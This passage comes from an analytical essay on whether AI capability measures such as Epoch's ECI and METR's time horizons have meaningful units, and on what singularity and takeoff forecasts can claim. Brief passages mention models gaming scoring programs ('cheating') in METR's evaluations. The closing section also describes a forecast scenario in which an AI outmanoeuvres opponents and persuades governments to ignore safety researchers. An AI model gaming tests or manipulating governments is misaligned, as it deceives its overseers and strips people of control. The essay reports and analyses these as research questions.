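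| 0.999 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The success rate rises in a straight line, so the number of tasks per failure, A, follows dA/dt = A², the equation that gave a finite-time singularity in the first section.

Rescaling cannot change the following:

- **Order.** A better system stays better, and a period without progress stays one.
- **The date at which AI reaches a given level.** The machine got three tasks in four right after nine months, whatever number one attaches to that achievement. The same goes for the resources it took to get there.
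- **Speed ratios between the same two levels.** If people would need ten years to get from one level to another and AI needs one, the ratio is ten on every scale. As Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year even if the curve kept its shape.
- **A finite-time singularity**, provided that the rescaling sends unbounded values to unbounded values. The last two columns both become infinite at the end of the year. The success rate does not, because it squeezes an infinite range into 100 per cent.

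It can change these:

- **Whether growth is linear, exponential or accelerating.** Even "accelerating" has two senses, as Thorstad notes. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage rate stays the same. On a logarithmic scale it does not accelerate in either sense.
- **The doubling time.** Tasks per failure doubled from 2 to 4 in three months and from 4 to 8 in half that. The success rate took three months to double from 25 to 50 per cent, and six to double again.
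- **Which of two advances is the bigger leap.** Going from 50 to 75 per cent is a bigger step than going from 75 to 87.5 per cent. In tasks per failure it is a smaller one, and on the logarithmic scale the two are equal.

A theorist has less freedom when comparing two processes, because both must be measured on the same scale. The theorist can choose the scale on which progress by human researchers forms a straight line. On that scale, the slope of AI's curve at each level, divided by the slope of the human line, is the speed ratio at that level. The theorist cannot flatten AI's curve without bending the human line.

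### Ord's conditions for a singularity

Since a singularity survives so many changes of scale, it is worth knowing what would produce one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds up the climbing times from the starting level, A₀, all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, capability passes every finite level before time t*. The total is 1 if f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, but it is infinite if f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

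In the usual models, where f is a power of A, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this need not hold for other functions, using the counterexample dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 10, capability reaches about 520 at time 1 and 24 million at time 2, and has 21 digits at time 3, but it does not become infinite in finite time. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially, and the logarithm of the logarithm grows linearly. Growth is therefore faster than exponential on only the first of these three scales, but there is no singularity on any of them.

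Ord thinks the equation could plausibly arise, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit a little from one another's work. But squaring log A in the equation is enough to bring back the singularity.

Both equations assume that each small improvement speeds up the next one immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design and train a successor before that successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains.

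With continuous feedback, f(A) = A² gave a singularity at time 1. If each machine instead takes one unit of time to build the next, and each step raises capability by the square of its current level, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but capability stays finite at every step.

Ord proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires two things. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and capability must eventually pass every level. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little:

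- If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* units of time, there is no singularity, even if every machine multiplies its level A by 2 to the power of A.
- If it takes 1/*n*^1.01, there is one, even if the *n*th step adds only 1/*n*.

Ord takes a more concrete example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then think twice as fast when running on the new computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

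Ord finds it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI may be able to improve the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. His expectation is that growth speeds up while the loops get shorter, settles into a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. (The exponential phase assumes that each round improves capability by the same percentage, which again depends on the scale.)

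Generation time can be measured with a clock, so nobody has to agree on a scale for capability first. Doubling time lacks this advantage because it depends on both how long each round of the loop takes and how much capability it adds. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. But the companies would need to agree on what counts as one round, and Ord admits that some loops have no distinct generations.

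### Which infinities matter

Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so we can use either to ask whether growth is approaching a singularity. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The logarithm of intelligence would also approach infinity at 18 months.

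Tasks per failure and success rate are not similar, and the choice between them does matter. Ord borrows from physics the distinction between a real infinity and one produced by the choice of coordinates. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, one quantity became infinite at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the coordinates he had used. Similarly, a machine with infinitely many tasks per failure is perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind but may still be unable to do harder ones. Ord says the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, could likewise go to infinity while people remained better at learning on the job or at creative work.

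A theorist who predicts a singularity, in which some number becomes infinite, therefore has to say what that number measures. The prediction is dramatic only if the number measures something that can't simply reach perfection, and we can't tell from a formula whether it does.

### No finite record can show a singularity

Even with a suitable measure, past progress cannot confirm that a singularity is coming, because Ord's integral covers every level up to infinity and any record of progress stops at a finite level.

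Suppose capability follows dA/dt = A² from level 1 at time 0 to level 1,000 at time 0.999. The same history could continue in two ways. If capability stays on this curve, it becomes infinite at time 1. If its percentage growth rate stops rising at time 0.999, it continues as a very fast exponential and reaches about 2,700 at time 1.

Ord gives an example of growth that is faster than exponential but does not lead to a singularity. Capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the growth rate keeps rising in this way. Many people would take the first three months as a sign of a singularity. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range are only weak evidence about what comes next, unless one already knows the form of the equation.

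Thorstad had raised a similar objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, Chalmers pointed to the gap between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out.

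A dated prediction of a singularity is easier to refute than to confirm. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection of about 11 billion for 2100. The population is still finite in 2026, and the prediction was easy to test because everyone agrees how to count people.

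### Earning equal units from order alone

A ranking alone sometimes leaves a scale less arbitrary than these examples suggest. In 1964, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that order can be enough to establish equal units when the thing being ranked depends on two inputs that trade off against each other. The economist Gérard Debreu had found the result independently. Luce and Tukey's method is called conjoint measurement. Narens and Luce (1986) give the examples of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity, and loudness, which depends on a sound's intensity and frequency.

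Jones's Hex agents can illustrate the method. An agent plays better if it has had more training, or if it searches through more positions before each move. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for roughly a fifteenfold cut in search. Imagine that somebody knows only which agents are equally good, and finds these ties:

1. An agent with 1 unit of training and a search of 15 positions ties with one that has 10 units and a search of 1.
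2. An agent with 10 units and a search of 15 ties with one that has 100 units and a search of 1.
3. An agent with 100 units and a search of 15 ties with one that has 1,000 units and a search of 1.

Increasing training from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000 makes up for the same change in search each time. The three increases are equal in that sense, although nobody has put a number on how well any agent plays.

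The method works only if more training helps at every level of search and more search helps at every level of training. It also requires a condition called double cancellation. Here (a, x) denotes an agent with training a and search x. If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x). If a set of agents broke this rule, we could not reproduce their ranking by scoring training and search separately and adding the scores, so the claim that such a scale exists can be refuted.

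If the conditions hold and each input has enough levels to compare, the scores form an interval scale. A finite set of comparisons may not determine the scores that precisely, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when it does.

Even in the ideal case, we still have to choose whether to add the numbers for training and search or multiply them. Physicists usually multiply, as with mass and velocity. Luce and Narens (1983) explain that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and that this version is equally satisfactory. Allowing only addition or multiplication rules out every other kind of rescaling. But each tenfold increase in an agent's training adds a fixed amount to its play if the inputs add, and multiplies its play by a fixed factor if they multiply. The ties between agents are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose between the additive reading and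 the proportional one.

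## Do today's AI indices supply a scale with equal units?

Forecasters who want a single number for AI capability mostly use one of two measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores each model on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, with a disputed bend in 2024, while the longest time horizon has risen along a steepening curve from minutes to many hours. The two measures use almost the same formula, and most of the difference in shape comes from a logarithm, yet people cite the ECI graph as evidence of steady progress and the time-horizon graph as evidence of exponential progress.

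### How Epoch builds its index

A benchmark is a set of test problems on which an AI model scores between 0 and 100 per cent. Any one benchmark is informative for only a limited time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100. ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch can do this because many models have taken several benchmarks. If models that score 90 per cent on one benchmark tend to score 20 per cent on another, the second is harder, and Epoch can compare a new model that took only the second with an old one that took only the first.

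Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have the same difficulty of 145.4.

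| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates these capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole collection of scores. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. The zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

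Two fixed points define Epoch AI's scale, as they do the Celsius scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

### One formula, two graphs

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each one, then runs AI models on them. For each model it fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, to predict the chance of success from the human time:

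chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time, β is the slope for that model, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. It will complete 67 per cent of half-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 33 per cent of two-hour tasks. A model with the same slope and a two-hour horizon has the same success rates on tasks twice as long.

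In METR's formula, log h corresponds to capability and log t to difficulty. Epoch publishes C directly, but METR publishes h, which grows exponentially when log h grows linearly. The next table compares METR's horizons with Epoch AI's scores for the same three models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) | Logarithm of horizon (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 | 2.0 |
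| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 | 9.5 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the ECI score rose by 23.8 points and METR's time horizon doubled about six times. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score rose by 5 points and the horizon doubled 1.3 times. Both steps come to just under four points per doubling, compared with Epoch's rough figure of five when it launched the index. Anyone could therefore make ECI look explosive by plotting 2 to the power of ECI/4, or make METR's curve look steady by plotting its logarithm, as METR itself often does. Choosing between these plots means choosing between the additive and proportional readings of the same models' progress.

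### Are the doublings equal steps?

In August 2026 a critic argued in an essay on an online forum that neither measure is an interval scale of capability. The critic first compared METR's horizons with the percentage of tasks each model completed. The horizon grew roughly exponentially with this raw score, doubling about every 6 percentage points.

Every model attempts the same tasks, so the number it gets right almost determines the log h that METR's formula assigns to it. The tasks take humans from seconds to many hours, and they are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of that time. Completing a few more tasks therefore multiplies the length of the tasks a model can do by some factor.

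METR's exponential isn't true by definition, because human time might have turned out to be a poor guide to which tasks AI models fail. But the critic suspects that the pattern is mostly a fact about people. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need rises steeply, from seconds for a familiar multiplication to weeks or months for a question in a doctoral exam. Psychologists commonly model response times as growing exponentially with the amount by which difficulty exceeds ability. Whether something is a "two-hour task" also depends on who does it, since METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on some tasks taken from METR's code.

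The last two rows of the table show that Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5 and added 426 minutes to a record of 293. If horizon measures capability directly, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80 per cent horizon, it would be only 40 per cent as big as everything before it. The critic treats this odd result as a reason to take logarithms, but admits that our intuitions about "bigger" may themselves be logarithmic. The admission matters because somebody who pays for work by the hour might have good reason to count hours. That would justify using the horizon for that purpose, but wouldn't make it a measure of intelligence.

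Taking logarithms doesn't make the steps equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and roughly linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that assumes every doubling is equally hard would be inaccurate around that range.

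### Where ECI gets its intervals

Epoch's data consist of scores, so Epoch uses a logistic curve to convert differences in score into differences in capability. If three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve places them 0, 2 and 4 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the two gaps are equal. If capability were instead proportional to the score, the second gap would be about a quarter the size of the first. Psychologists sometimes use an S-curve based on the normal distribution, which would make the second gap about a fifth smaller than the first.

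Swapping one sensible S-curve for another would probably change ECI little, as the critic accepts, citing a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI and a model's rank. If we just number the models from worst to best, the graph looks much the same. This is reassuring about the broad picture, but it isn't evidence for the intervals between scores, because ranking discards them. A rank also depends on how many models companies release. If a company released its next big model in a hundred small instalments, the top rank would rise by a hundred instead of one.

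The deeper difficulty is that Epoch must assume every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and slope. Benchmark designers choose problems that current models can partly solve. Suppose AI progress were slowing, but each new benchmark picked up finer differences than the last. Scores would keep climbing at the old pace. Epoch gives each benchmark its own slope to correct for this, which works if the curves share a shape. If each benchmark may follow its own rising curve, we can stretch any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to fit the same scores, so the scores determine only the order of the models. The critic sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all have the same curve, and thinks the data are too sparse to show whether they do.

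Epoch's claim of equal units does have a definite meaning. If we treat a benchmark score as a chance of success, then in the formula each extra point of ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, wherever on the scale the model starts. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Elo ratings have the same property for chess opponents. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, which limits the influence of scores near 0 or 100 per cent, where different S-curves disagree most.

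A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that ECI draws on far more varied data than METR's tasks, and so is more likely to follow a straight line if AI progress is linear. This is a good argument for preferring ECI to log horizon as a measure of *general* ability, but it doesn't show that progress in the underlying ability has equal units that an index could measure.

A single scale may also not be enough. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes a version with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps) and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which shifted by months or years the dates when AI would overtake various groups of people. At best, then, ECI has equal units of success on problems like those in its benchmarks. Epoch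 warns that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most important use of equal units so far has been in the claim that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* adds that METR's series accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. The two measures use different tasks and seem to agree.

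*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a later, more careful test by Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics problems and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best.

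The critic thinks the measuring instruments may have produced the bend. METR's original suite combined 66 very short tasks with longer ones, and the bend comes at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks and are starting to make progress on the long ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, all of which have to succeed. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score on single-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden speed-up once progress is measured mainly on the longer tasks.

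METR's formula cannot correct for this, because it fits a single slope to each AI model's results on short and long tasks alike. The critic found that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task makes its time horizon *fall* by about 25 per cent. This happens because failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so that it drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) confirms the problem, finding that for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

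The record horizon crossed Fithian's flat stretch, from 4 to 30 minutes, somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If that range was unusually easy to cross, the horizon would have grown unusually fast there even if ability improved steadily.

The argument is weaker against ECI. The critic calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones, but ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper slopes alone would not create a bend if the curves share a shape. The critic therefore relies on the further claim that the new benchmarks lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If so, the index changed what it measures at about the time those models arrived.

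That may be true, but reasoning models did become better at mathematics and coding. The disagreement is about whether to call this an acceleration in general capability. Epoch notes that the three measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML is consistent with both explanations. The critic points out that it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it should be free of the distortion. Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for that setting. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in the trend reliably.

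In Epoch's latest figures, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models gained 6. But the record-setting reasoning models start at 136.6, with o1-mini, and the other record-setting models end at 137.6, with GPT-4.5, so the two groups covered almost entirely different parts of the scale. Comparing their rates is valid only if a point above 137 represents as much capability as a point below it. If points above 137 represented a little less than half as much, the two groups would have improved at about the same rate.

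However, rescaling can't change the fact that reasoning models had taken the lead, only the size of the gap. The reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 two months later. Their 90 per cent intervals don't overlap.

A commenter asked the critic what evidence could settle the matter, and proposed three checks on ECI:

- Replace the logistic curve with other common curves and see whether the speed-up survives.
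- Score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it did.
- Let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came out before or after the model.

The commenter didn't think Epoch had run the first check. The critic guessed that the speed-up would survive it and would shrink only a little under the second. But the critic would not count survival as confirmation, though if the speed-up vanished, that would be strong evidence against ECI's intervals. This makes the artefact theory rather hard to refute. The critic suggested a narrower version that would be easier to test, by looking for the bend only in benchmarks that have similar slopes and cover the whole period around 2024.

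### A sigmoid that later models could test

A published measure allows people to make predictions that can fail, even if it is flawed as a scale of capability. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve that levels off, to METR's data on the 15 models it had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, was 6 June 2025. METR had previously reported that a sigmoid would put this point far in the future.

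Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against METR's values, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison depends on the scale, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in logarithms. Predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 1-minute horizon adds 81 to the total squared error in minutes, and predicting 4 hours for a model with a 3-hour horizon adds 3,600. In logarithms, the first error is much larger. Measuring in minutes therefore gives most of the weight to the last few models. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back for a test. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

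The inflection also depends on the scale. A curve that is a sigmoid in minutes has no inflection on a logarithmic scale, because its percentage growth falls from the start, slowly at first. Epoch used a logarithmic scale and found that METR's series had sped up in 2024.

But the claim that the horizon in minutes follows this curve is definite, and we can work out roughly what it ruled out. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at its inflection, which here was in June, two months before GPT-5 came out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a new set of tasks, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. That is 55 per cent above its old value, which was therefore about 138. Even if all the error in the fit fell on GPT-5, the curve could have been no higher than about 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and it was lower in June. Its ceiling was therefore below five and a half hours.

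Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours. The new tasks explain part of the difference, but raising the ceiling by 55 per cent, the amount by which GPT-5's horizon rose, only brings it to about 8 hours. The Opus 4.6 result alone might not have been conclusive, since METR found that the model's horizon falls by 40 per cent without the publicly available tasks. By April, though, the record was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, but a plateau below 8 hours is very hard to reconcile with these results.

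Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which overall capability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each following its own sigmoid. They proved that if several such curves rise one after another, their product can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's predictions stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then fell below it.

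They said they were offering a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not a forecast, and urged people to check both against later data. The simple sigmoid failed within months. The second model needs to be tested in the second half of 2026, and METR changed its tasks again before that period ended.

### What a named measure leaves open

Someone who predicts that "the time horizon will keep doubling at its present rate" has named a measure but not a rate, because the rate depends on the period used to estimate it. METR's January 2026 analysis gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series, which starts in 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in eleven months at the fastest. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*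 predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Testing that prediction requires deciding which earlier period counts as the normal pace.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a new task set in January, its estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which steepened the trend without any new model. Individual estimates are also imprecise. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

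METR's results also depend on how it scores cheating, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecaster who had specified the measure, the tasks and the success rate, but not how to score cheating, could have claimed success or failure from the same runs.

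ECI's values change too, though usually less. Epoch estimates all of them together, so new results can alter an old model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has gone from 154.0 in one edition to 153.1 in another. Epoch says it may also change the two models that fix the scale. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* generally uses the latest official scores, but the person who decides the outcome may adjust them if their meaning changes. This keeps the question answerable, but the answer then depends partly on that person's judgement.

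METR's latest update, from November 2026, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The measured growth rate of the time horizon therefore depends on what share of METR's tasks require judgement.

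The trend may also differ for work inside companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is evidence against using a prediction about METR's tasks to predict progress on research work, though it doesn't refute the prediction about METR's tasks.

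A claim that METR made in the same month depends more directly on equal units. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.9 on the company's index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and explains that a year now brings progress that would previously have taken two. That holds only if the points gained recently represent as much improvement as the lower points gained earlier. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

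The index is Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, it uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. METR also had results from unreleased models. The blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Epoch's public index has still risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since September 2024. A 2025 prediction that "ECI will accelerate within a year" would therefore have come true on Anthropic's index and failed on Epoch's.

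## Can economic output stand in for capability?

Nobody has agreed on how to score an AI model, but governments have long had an established way to measure economic output. In 2018 Paul Christiano used output to define a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that similar pairs should occur earlier, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

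Christiano thought the dispute about takeoff mostly concerned what AI would do before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He expected somebody to build slightly worse AI first, because it would be easier to build, and he thought it would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected AI that could raise economic output by half in a year to arrive before AI that could double it, probably years earlier. In his description of the opposing view, growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent.

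Even a "slow" takeoff, in which economic output doubles in four years, requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the rate of recent decades.

### Two growth paths

In both of these invented paths, world output doubles within one year for the first time in year 6.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
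| 1 | 4% | 104 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 129 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 25% | 161 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 40% | 226 | 10% | 127 |
| 6 | 100% | 452 | 100% | 255 |

The takeoff is slow on path A because output had more than doubled in the four years before year 6, from 104 to 226. It is fast on path B, where output had risen by only 24 per cent over the same four years, from 103 to 127. The prediction "growth will accelerate" would be true of both paths.

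Classifying the paths doesn't require measuring AI capability. Output has a unit and a true zero, so plotting it on a logarithmic axis doesn't change the year in which it doubled. The condition does need to specify that the four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, path B would also count as slow, since its output rose from 106 to 255 in the four years to the end of year 6.

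A prediction of slow takeoff can be confirmed before explosive growth happens, but it can be refuted only afterwards. An economist on path A could announce a slow takeoff at the end of year 5, while an economist on path B would have to wait for the one-year doubling, and then for the statistics, before ruling one out.

### Has output ever jumped like this before?

In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo extended the condition to any length of time. He took estimates of gross world product (the combined output of all countries) from Wikipedia, which drew most of them from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, he calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long.

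He found two apparent exceptions to the rule. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, with no sign that it had ever doubled in 24,000 years or less before. At the pace just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Output doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Every doubling after 3000 BC, including those of the industrial revolution, followed a slower one that satisfies the rule.

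The Middle Ages were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The only reason the case doesn't count is that output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery, which Kokotajlo thought was perhaps a different kind of event.

On these figures, a fast takeoff would be the first in 5,000 years. But both exceptions fall where the data are sparsest. Estimates for prehistory are thousands of years apart, so output could have doubled and collapsed between two of them undetected. In a later debate about such figures, one participant called the standard estimates "kind of made-up". AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the calculation was temporarily wrong, which makes the result harder to check.

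### Losing control before growth moves

A forecaster argued in a forum essay that economic output is a poor guide to what people worry about. In the forecaster's view, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Companies must design products, build factories and displace established competitors to speed up the whole world economy. Taking political power might be quicker, and an AI system might not even need to do that if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers.

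The forecaster described two scenarios in which Christiano's definition gives the wrong label:

- **Gradual AI, fast by the definition.** AI improves over many years, companies make large profits from it, and smaller accidents alert the public. But new technology takes years to spread, so output hardly moves until AI research runs away. Growth then goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent a year.
- **Sudden AI, slow by the definition.** A government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, and the point of no return passes. Because it is so expensive, the economy speeds up only gradually, and a four-year doubling comes first.

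The essay also draws a parallel with 1700, when Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter replied that the United Kingdom's population grew by an average of 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39 per cent from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76 per cent from 1700 to 1820. By those figures, growth had already sped up while the conquests were happening. The forecaster pointed to a world output series in which growth before 1700 was no faster than in some earlier periods, but granted that the parallel was weaker than it had seemed and that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output.

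Christiano wasn't persuaded either. According to the forecaster, he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products. That would let them deploy each one in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

How long deployment takes is an empirical question that neither of them could settle in advance. But the objection does show that we shouldn't use output as an alarm, because someone who waits for output to double within four years before worrying about AI could wait too long.

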